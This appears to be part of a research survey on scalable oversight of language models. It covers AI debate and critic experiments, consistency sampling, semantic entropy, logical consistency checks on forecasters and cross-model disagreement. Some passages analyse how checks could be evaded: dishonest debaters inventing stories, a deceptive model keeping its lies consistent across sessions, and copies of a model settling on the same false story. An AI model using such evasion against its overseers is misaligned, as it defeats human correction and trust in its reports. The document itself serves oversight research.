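The program's markings help only if the judge uses them, and at first the model judge didn't. Khan and colleagues took finished debates on 150 questions and relabeled one side's verified quotations as unverified. With the original instructions, accuracy stayed about the same whichever side they changed, so the judge was giving unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones. After they rewrote the instructions to stress the markings, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were marked unverified and low when the right side's were.

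The low figure shows a different weakness. The judge discounted the right side's genuine quotations because they were falsely labeled. A judge that relies on a checker will repeat the checker's mistakes. Exact matching makes few mistakes, and most of them are false alarms caused by small copying errors. Using an entailment checker to assign the "verified" label would be riskier, because those checkers accept many unsupported claims.

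Khan and colleagues say their results depend on verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not tell. They expect debates in other fields to need equivalents, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics.

### Why an opponent helps

Consultants had the same quotation tool as debaters, yet human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 mistaken verdicts to find the causes, and could assign more than one cause to each.

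In 74% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support that answer and avoided the ones that would have refuted it. Menick and colleagues had worried about this kind of selective quotation in GopherCite. Judges asked for contrary evidence, usually without success, and then couldn't tell whether the consultant was honest and had none to show or was dishonest and hiding it.

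An opponent makes silence informative. Suppose that the judge starts out undecided, that a damaging passage exists whenever an answer is wrong, and that no such passage exists when it is right. A dishonest consultant never quotes the passage, so its absence leaves the chance that the answer is wrong at 50%. An opponent who has read the story and wants to win might find and quote the passage 80% of the time. If the opponent quotes nothing damaging, the chance that the answer is wrong falls to

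(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 17%

With an opponent who finds the passage only half the time, the figure is 33%. The benefit depends on how well the opponent searches.

The mistakes in debates fit this account. In 67% of them, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its evidence poorly. Often the debater didn't use a passage in the story that clearly proved the answer or refuted the other side. Other debaters repeated quotations from earlier rounds. In 26% of the mistakes, the correct side hadn't responded adequately to its opponent. People were considerably less accurate when they judged debates between weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

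Better debaters wouldn't remove every mistake. In 26% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences beyond the text. These cases resemble the FABLES claims about the themes of novels. Judges who misread the debate or overlooked key evidence contributed to another 25%.

### What happens when nothing is hidden

Khan and colleagues hid the stories partly because debate had failed in their earlier experiments, where nothing was hidden. When GPT-4 both debated and judged, debate did worse than the best ordinary prompt on nine of ten benchmarks. When GPT-4 debated and the weaker Claude 2 judged, debate didn't improve on Claude 2's own answers. Their explanation is that a judge who has all the material can work out an answer and disregard the debate, but has to rely on the debaters when the story is hidden. Hiding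 the story is therefore a sensible way to study debate, but it also favours debate.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) directly compared tasks that hide a source from the judge with tasks that don't. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of equal or lower ability judged. Three of the nine tasks came with an article that the judge couldn't see. The other six hid nothing and included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images.

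Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on both kinds of task. But consultancy is a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues point out, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. The judge answering alone is a stronger baseline, and when the article was hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, was more accurate with debate than alone. Even weak judges were more accurate still when given the article, so an operator who can show the judge the source should do that instead of staging a debate.

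On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the advantage mostly disappeared:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debaters as capable as itself, so its result has little bearing on weaker overseers. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, and conclude that debate helped them slightly or not at all. They suspect that these judges had little practice at assessing debates because they were trained on direct questions.

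They also tested a model that picks its own side, as it does in ordinary use. Judges accepted a consultant's chosen answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When the same model had to defend its choice against an opponent, judges caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

On the tasks with hidden articles, judges were nevertheless more accurate overall with the consultant. The model had chosen correctly on 88% of those questions, so a judge who always agreed with it would be right 88% of the time without catching any of its errors.

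### When a critic helps a weaker judge

The mixed results might depend on which models argue and which one judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. One copy of the stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it. In the debates, another copy acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. Hidden tests and answer grids determined whether each solution was actually correct.

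The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked something for themselves:

| Stronger model | Judge | Gain from critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
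| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are large, although a simpler prompt halved the first gain to 7.3 points. In those rows, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed about the same. The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance.

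Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must treat the critic's points as claims to check. In the two failed pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it. Because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more.

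A critic of a program can name an input that makes it fail, and a judge who couldn't have written the program may still be able to trace what it does with that input. Such an objection helps with a gap in ability, as a verified quotation helps with a gap in information, by giving the judge something small enough to check. This also explains why long exchanges added little. One critique was enough, and verdicts with and without the later rebuttals agreed in 94% to 99% of cases. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described are hard because nobody can produce such an objection to them.

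In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, so the judge was only about as reliable as the critic. The critics were giving their own opinion, and the experiment didn't test critics that try to mislead.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about ten scientific and technological developments. One question, about supersonic aircraft, was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Participants chose an answer, read one debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

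The gain from debate is smaller than it looks because the debate group began below 50%, so people who forgot their beliefs and guessed would also have improved. The experiment also only partly tests an ability gap. Most participants could have understood the answer about supersonic aircraft if they had looked it up, so they lacked information, and they had no verified quotations to supply it. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall may be due to chance.

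### Accepting an answer only after enough passed checks

In all these experiments, the judge weighs the arguments, so a persuasive falsehood can win. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a stricter rule, under which the reviewer counts only passed checks, not explanations, as evidence for a claim. If a check fails, the reviewer rejects the claim. The evidence score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q, where q is the highest possible chance that the check passes a false claim. The reviewer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ.

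If q is the same for every check, a false claim passes n checks with probability at most qⁿ, and the reviewer accepts only once qⁿ is no larger than δ. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is therefore at most δ. The proof holds even if the model adapts its answers as the review proceeds. It also allows for human error. If the reviewer carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, the rule replaces q with

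q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The number of checks needed depends heavily on the task. Suppose a model claims that C is the product of two large matrices, A and B. The reviewer can pick a random vector t of zeros and ones and compare A(Bt) with Ct, which is much less work than multiplying the matrices. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so q = 1/2. If the reviewer makes no errors, five passed checks are enough for δ = 0.05, since (1/2)⁵ is about 0.03.

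A conference schedule is much harder to certify this way. Suppose it has to meet 100 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two sessions at once, and the reviewer checks one at random each time. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, each check has a 1/100 chance of testing that requirement. For a reviewer who gets 90% of checks right, q̄ is 0.991, and the schedule must pass 332 checks to be accepted at δ = 0.05. Checking all 100 requirements once would take less work. More checks also make it more likely that a reviewer's mistake will cause a correct schedule to fail.

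Random checking is efficient only when an error shows up in many of the possible checks, as it does in the matrix example. A RAG answer with one unsupported claim among many resembles the schedule instead, and so does a proof with a single false step.

Most faithfulness checks fail a more basic requirement, which is that q must hold whatever the model writes. An entailment checker that accepts 20% of unsupported claims on a benchmark doesn't have a q of 0.2, since a model might find wording that the checker accepts far more often, like the filler sentences that Ramprasad and Wallace tried. Exact string matching meets the requirement, but only for the claim that certain words appear in the source, so a debater can still fill an argument for the wrong answer with quotations that all pass.

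In the paper's simulations, which don't use this acceptance rule, a weak judge did well on some questions and poorly on others. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged answers from the stronger Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 6.1% of them, and 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that its judge was a smaller model. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, with Sonnet answering normally, Haiku accepted 32.1% of the wrong initial answers without any change but only 25.0% of the right ones, so its approval there was no evidence that an answer was correct.

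### A protocol for a RAG-based oversight test

An experiment with a RAG system could separate the two gaps. A team would collect documents too recent for the models to have seen in training, have the system answer questions about them, and split the answers into claims. The errors should be ones the system makes on its own, because detectors catch planted errors too easily. At least two people would read the full documents and label each claim as supported or unsupported, and another person would settle disagreements. The labelers would also mark answers that omit a passage that would change the conclusion. Finding such passages is an opponent's main advantage, and labels on individual claims would not capture it.

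These labels are the hidden anchor. The models and judges never see them. The researchers who write the prompts and choose the cut-offs don't see them either, and work with a separate practice set instead. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) likewise kept correct answers out of debate training and used them only to audit the judge.

Two judges would each assess the claims with and without the source:

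| | Source hidden | Source visible |
|---|---|---|
| Capable judge | Information gap | Reference result |
| Weaker judge | Both gaps | Ability gap |

If the weaker judge does nearly as well as the labellers once it has the source, there is no real ability gap for an oversight method to close. The team should therefore use the practice set to find kinds of claim that this judge gets wrong even when it has the source, such as those that depend on how several clauses of a contract interact.

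In each of the four conditions, the judge would work with three levels of help:

1. The judge sees only the question and the claim, plus the source if it is visible.
2. The answering model also defends its claim, with a program verifying its quotations.
3. A second model that has the full documents adds one critique, also with verified quotations, and may agree or disagree.

The team would repeat the third level with a critic instructed to get the judge to accept unsupported claims and reject supported ones. This would cover the case that Elasky and colleagues left open.

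The main measurement is the judge's false-positive rate. The team should set the cut-off on the practice set so that the judge accepts about 90% of supported claims, which prevents a judge from looking good by rejecting everything. With 400 unsupported claims, a false-positive rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about four points, and more if several claims come from the same answer. The team should also score the critic alone and record how often the judge checks the critic's points, because those two figures separated success from failure in the programming and puzzle experiments.

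The clearest evidence against transfer would be if the critique sharply lowered the false-positive rate when the source is hidden but made no difference to the weaker judge who can already see it. The method would then be supplying missing information, not helping the judge assess the reasoning. Before the experiment starts, the team should commit to this interpretation and decide how small a difference counts as none.

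A benefit for the weaker judge would be encouraging, but one judge can't show whether it lasts as the gap widens. The team could add judges of several strengths and see how the benefit changes. If it shrinks steadily as the judges get weaker, that would also count against transfer, because people overseeing a far more capable system would be in the position of the weakest judges. It would also count against transfer if a misleading critic left the judge worse off than no help at all, since an overseer of unverifiable work has no labels to tell a misleading critic from an honest one.

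## Repeated sampling and logical consistency

Two checks need neither a source nor a gold label. Consistency sampling asks a model the same question several times and treats disagreement between the answers as a warning. The other check asks logically related questions and looks for answers that can't all be true. Both are attractive for scalable oversight because an overseer can use them on outputs that nobody can verify. They can expose errors but can't show that an answer is right, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will pass consistency sampling.

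### Comparing an answer with other samples

Language models choose words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) used this variation to look for invented facts, which should vary more than true ones.

SelfCheckGPT draws 20 more answers from the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original answer with all of them. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing, including similarity of wording, word counts and an entailment model. The best was to ask ChatGPT whether each sample supports the sentence and record 0 for yes and 1 for no. The sentence's score is the average over the N samples:

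S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

If 15 of the 20 samples support a sentence, it scores 5/20 = 0.25, and a higher score means the sentence is more likely to be wrong. This is an entailment check that uses the model's other answers in place of the source.

For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guessing scores the percentage of sentences in the category being sought. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 at finding sentences with errors, but guessing alone would score 73.0. It scored 67.1 at finding accurate sentences, compared with 27.0 for guessing. Measures based on the probabilities that GPT-3 gave its own words scored at most 87.5 at finding errors and 54.0 at finding accurate sentences.

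The check worked better when the researchers replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the actual Wikipedia article. Its correlation with human ratings of whole articles rose from 0.78 to 0.86. The gain was larger for detecting seriously wrong sentences in articles that weren't entirely made up, where the score rose from 53.2 to 65.3. An operator who has a relevant source should therefore check against it before drawing more samples.

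### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Two answers can differ in wording without disagreeing, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the samples by meaning before measuring how much they vary. A language model judges whether two answers entail each other, and if both directions hold, the answers go into the same group. Entropy then measures how evenly the samples are spread over the groups. In the simplest version, with M samples and n_c of them in group c, it is

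H = −Σ (n_c / M) ln(n_c / M)

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when the Eiffel Tower opened. Six answers say 1889, three say 1887 and one says 1900. The entropy is

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples, and ten with the same meaning would give 0. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so the entropy would still be 0.90 if six answers had been 1887 and three 1889. Ten answers of 1887 would give 0, as would ten answers of 1889.

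Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with six models, using ten samples per question. The average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording and 0.687 for a detector trained on labelled answers. They removed the reference passages from the questions because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study. The results therefore apply to models answering from memory, not to RAG systems.

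Grouping can wrongly separate compatible answers. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

Longer answers need an extra step, because one biography may cover a person's family and the next their career even when the model is sure about both. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and measured the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims by GPT-4 about 21 lesser-known people, this method detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

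### Errors that the model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, where the model might have answered differently with another random seed. They say it doesn't cover misconceptions learned in training, systematic failures of reasoning, or lies a model tells in pursuit of a reward. They call it progress on part of the scalable oversight problem. The size of that part depends on how often models repeat the same errors across samples.

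Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, gave repeated errors a strict definition. They took a model's greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the most likely next word, and drew 15 more answers at random. If all 16 mean the same thing and the answer is wrong, it is a self-consistent error:

r₁ ≡ r₂ ≡ … ≡ r₁₅ ≡ r_greedy, and r_greedy is wrong

They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, on trivia and school science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Sampling would therefore miss a larger share of a larger model's errors. For example, if a small model makes 30 varying errors and 10 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 10 of each, the self-consistent share rises from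 a quarter to a half. The nine models date from 2024, and it is unknown whether the pattern holds for the much stronger models of 2026.

Tan and colleagues also tested four kinds of detector on four models. The table gives the range of AUROC scores:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
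| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier on internal activations, same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Classifier on internal activations, other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly on self-consistent errors, because the definition picks out errors with almost no entropy. Some correct answers do vary, so the errors can look more reliable than the correct answers. The detectors in the other rows don't compare samples and also did worse, which is better evidence that these errors are hard to detect. The classifiers did best, but they are trained on labelled answers, and they lost accuracy on self-consistent errors when the labels came from a different dataset. Adding evidence from a second model helped in nearly every case.

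*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) estimated how common repeated errors are, using a looser definition. The researchers drew three samples per question from four models with seven or eight billion parameters and looked at questions on which no sample contained the correct answer. They counted an error as repeated if at least two samples agreed. For example, one model said three times that the footballer Masahito Noto plays baseball. Depending on the model and dataset, repeated errors made up 16% to 77% of all errors when the researchers matched answers by shared words, and 7% to 56% when they required two-way entailment.

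The matching method therefore has a large effect on the estimate. So does the definition of an error, because one of the paper's examples of a repeated error is a model saying three times that it couldn't tell which St George's Cathedral the question meant. Tan and colleagues require 16 matching answers, which would also exclude many cases in which only two of three samples agree.

Disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 on the repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 on the rest. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that this is largely circular, since they had sorted the errors by disagreement. They therefore also scored the full responses by overall similarity in wording and in meaning. Repeated errors were still harder to detect in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the gap in AUROC shrank from around 0.4 to between 0.08 and 0.29. In a smaller test that used separate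 samples for sorting and scoring, the gap remained on two datasets and nearly vanished on the third.

Looking inside the model may help. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) hypothesize that a model learns a true fact from many different texts but memorizes a stubborn error from a few, so the error should be more sensitive to small disturbances. They add random noise to the numbers that represent the question inside the model and measure how much this changes the gradient, the direction in which further training on the same answer would adjust the model.

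The method reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78 on answers that stayed largely the same over five samples, while semantic entropy reached 0.58 to 0.71. On one dataset, though, the method beat the simple group-counting version of semantic entropy by only 0.766 to 0.761. If the five samples had always agreed completely, counting groups would have scored exactly 0.5, so some samples probably still disagreed.

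The method needs access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Liew and colleagues also warn that it may flag rare true facts, because models memorize those in the same way. They consider this acceptable caution in high-stakes settings, but it is a serious drawback in specialist work, where many important facts are rare.

### Asking related questions

A model can give stable answers that contradict each other. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, a study of stock forecasts, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, and 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. Repeated sampling would therefore have flagged few problems, but many of the model's forecasts for related events were incompatible.

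Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed looking for such conflicts in models whose answers people can't verify. The overseer doesn't need to know the correct answers, only how they must relate to one another. If the inputs x₁, …, xₙ stand in a relation P, the correct answers must stand in a relation Q. A model f is consistent if, for all inputs,

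P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

One of their examples is the 2026 football World Cup. Argentina could win only by surviving the group stage, so its chance of winning couldn't exceed its chance of surviving. If a model had given 50% for winning and 40% for surviving, someone who knew nothing about football could have seen that at least one forecast was wrong, though not which one. If the model had given 50% and 80%, the forecasts would have been consistent, but both could still have been wrong.

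The proof also depends on the questions being related in the way the check assumes. If a paraphrase subtly changes the question, two different answers may both be right. Fluri and colleagues therefore checked their machine-written paraphrases by hand.

They began with chess because computers already play it far better than people. Leela Chess Zero, a leading engine, rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating a position without pawns or castling doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. The rating also shouldn't change when a player makes the only legal move, or the move the engine considers best.

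Leela was usually consistent. Rotating or reflecting the board changed its rating by more than 0.5 in only about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09%). But some failures were severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. That move allowed White to force checkmate, so Leela's estimate dropped to 0% once Black had played it. Someone who could never beat Leela could still find this mistake by comparing the two estimates.

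When Fluri and colleagues had Leela search eight times as many continuations, its failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. They also wrote a program that evolved positions to make Leela's ratings conflict, and it found up to nine times as many large failures as random search did. So an overseer who tests only a few random cases could easily conclude wrongly that a strong model is consistent.

The second test was forecasting. The table shows how often two OpenAI models seriously broke each rule, which for negation means that the two probabilities missed 100% by more than 20 points:

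| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation: the chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase: rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity: for example, a world record never gets worse | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the simpler rules but only slightly better on Bayes' rule, so harder checks may remain useful as models improve. Asking the exact same question four times showed that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the serious paraphrase violations.

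The third test was in law, where even experts disagree about the correct decision. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5 decide on bail for 1,560 real suspects, then changed each suspect's record to make it clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bal to the original suspect but approved it for a version with a worse record. They also tested a smaller model that predicted whether cases involved human rights violations. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact to which the model gave the most weight flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. Targeted search also found far more problems than random search in chess.

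### Consistent forecasters and accurate ones

A consistency score would be more useful if it also indicated accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) looks for this link using ten logical rules. It measures accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

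The link between consistency and accuracy depended heavily on the rule. The rule for conditional probability, P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B), was the most informative. Violations of it had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions, forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate.

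Some rules are too easy to satisfy. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten, including negation and paraphrase. It fails the conditional rule because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. The three rules it fails had the strongest correlations with accuracy on the news questions, although one of those correlations was much weaker on the market questions.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were also inconsistent. OpenAI's o1-mini broke the negation rule on more than half of the question pairs. Paleka and colleagues used a stricter cut-off than the earlier study, so this doesn't mean that o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4. Their cut-off was roughly equivalent to giving two rival parties a 50% and a 60% chance of winning the same election.

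Newer models still contradict themselves, but by widely varying amounts. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. In one example, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock would fall slightly the next day, a 38.33% chance that it would rise slightly, and an 81.67% chance that it would do one or the other. The first two add up to only 78.33%, so someone could bet on each separately and against the combination, and gain 3.34 cents per dollar of each bet whatever the stock did. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

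The largest guaranteed profit from betting against a set of forecasts measures how inconsistent they are. On average, it was 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B and 19.9 cents for the worst model, Mistral Small 3.2. The models' ranking by consistency closely matched their ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. However, the models were very similar in accuracy, and only 32 of the 105 pairs differed clearly.

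Consistency also depended on how the questions were asked. GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Its inconsistency almost disappeared when all 14 related questions were in one prompt instead of separate sessions. This may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested prediction markets reliably. An overseer should therefore ask related questions separately, because a model that sees them together can make its answers agree.

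Making a forecaster consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular rules and saw no reliable improvement on other rules or in accuracy.

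Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, got better results by training a second model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them. The original forecasts came from GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. The table compares this method with three simpler ones. Negative numbers are improvements, and the middle column covers sets of outcomes whose probabilities must add up to 100%.

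| Method | Brier score | Sums that miss 100% | Nested events out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained model told to reconcile | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Both methods that removed every contradiction were less accurate than the two that left some in place, and one of them was also less accurate than the original forecasts. The trained reconciler learned partly from known outcomes, which aren't available for unverifiable answers. An overseer also couldn't tell from consistency alone which row of the table a model belonged in.

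### False answers that fit together

A set of answers can pass every consistency check if it describes a world that could exist, even if that world isn't the real one. For example, Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but never produces conflicting forecasts.

Consistency checks can also miss learned misconceptions. The model that described Masahito Noto as a baseball player would contradict itself if it also named his football club. If it had learned a complete false biography, with a baseball team and a batting average, its answers about him would be consistent and the check would not detect the error.

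A bias that applies equally to every case also produces no contradiction for a consistency check to detect. A bail model that denies bail to everyone never favours a suspect with a worse record, so it passes the test that GPT-3.5 failed in 78 cases. A chess engine that overvalues bishops equally for both players gives a position the same rating when the players swap sides.

In a RAG system, the shared error may come from the source. If every sample receives the old guidebook that gives the Eiffel Tower's height as 324 metres, the model will probably say 324 every time, and the entropy will be 0. It may also correctly calculate that the tower is 24 metres taller than a 300-metre building, so related questions won't expose the error either. Omissions are just as hard to find this way, because the reports will agree if an agent leaves the same failed step out of each one.

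Consistency checks could catch deliberate deception more easily than honest mistakes. Fluri and colleagues suggest that these checks might expose lies, assuming it is easier to stay consistent when telling the truth. A model that lies about one fact has to adjust its answers to every question that depends on that fact, and it can't see its earlier answers if the overseer asks those questions in separate sessions.

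But a model can keep some lies consistent without remembering its earlier answers. A model that wants a project cancelled could overstate every cost by 20%, and its totals would still add up in every session. Copies of a model that share the same goal might also settle on the same false story without communicating, just as they repeat the same honest mistakes. None of these experiments tested a model that was trying to deceive its overseer, so it is still unknown how often lies produce contradictions.

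An overseer can improve the odds of catching errors by including questions with known answers. If the model gives the cost of a part as $120 and the supplier's invoice lists $100, the overseer knows which figure is wrong. A contradiction between two of the model's own answers can't show that. But checking known answers requires a source such as the invoice, and the overseer has one only for the parts of the work that someone can already verify.

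## Agreement between different models

Repeated sampling can't catch an error that a model makes every time, but a second model may not make the same error. Asking a second model can therefore catch some errors that sampling misses, still without a source or gold label. This works only when the two models get different claims wrong. They often get the same ones wrong, and this overlap tends to grow as models become more capable. Choosing a checker from another company helps less than one might expect.

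### When a second model disagrees

The model that said three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball would pass a sampling check. If a second model called him a footballer, the overseer would know that at least one model was wrong and could investigate.

Tan and colleagues give some reason for optimism. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. However, the Llama model is five times as large, so the overlap may be low simply because it is more accurate.

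*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost et al., 2026) measured disagreement between five models of seven to nine billion parameters from different companies. For each model, it calculated the gap between the average similarity in meaning among the model's own answers and the average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers. Similarities of 0.95 and 0.40, for example, give a gap of 0.55. Wrong answers had larger gaps than right ones, and the difference was clearest where the model's own answers agreed, which is where comparing samples from a single model fails to detect errors.

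The measure was most informative on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions and translation. Two good summaries of an article can differ without either being wrong, so disagreement on more open-ended tasks is weaker evidence of an error.

A second model also can't help if both models receive the same faulty source, such as the outdated guidebook.

### Scoring an answer without writing another one

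The second model doesn't have to produce its own answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give it the question together with the first model's answer. In a single pass, they read off the probability that the second model assigns to each token of that answer. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, the cross-model perplexity is

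CMP = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_T) / T)

If the second model assigns probabilities of 0.9 to each of an answer's two tokens, the perplexity is 1.1. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10, which suggests an error. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gave "1942" a low probability. The same forward pass through the second model also yields cross-model entropy, which measures how uncertain that model is at each position, regardless of which token the answer contains there.

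On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. On maths word problems, the figures were 0.62 and 0.58. On TriviaQA without supporting passages, the first model's own entropy did slightly better than either cross-model score.

Gorbett and Jana also tested whether the second model has to be more capable. On MMLU, the size of its accuracy advantage made no clear difference, and some of the best results came from pairs of similar size but different families. They conclude that different training is enough on multiple-choice questions like these, because the models make different confident errors. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.78 for pairs with a large gap in accuracy and 0.59 for pairs with a small one. Open questions require the second model to know facts that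 the first doesn't, and a model of the same size may lack the same facts. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, where their accuracy differed by one point, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

Models of the same size can differ in capability. One of the best MMLU results, an AUROC of 0.90, came from Qwen-7B checking OLMo-7B, but Qwen answered 72% of the questions correctly and OLMo only 56%. In every pair, the checker was at least as accurate as the model it checked, so the experiment didn't test the case that scalable oversight is about, in which the checker is weaker.

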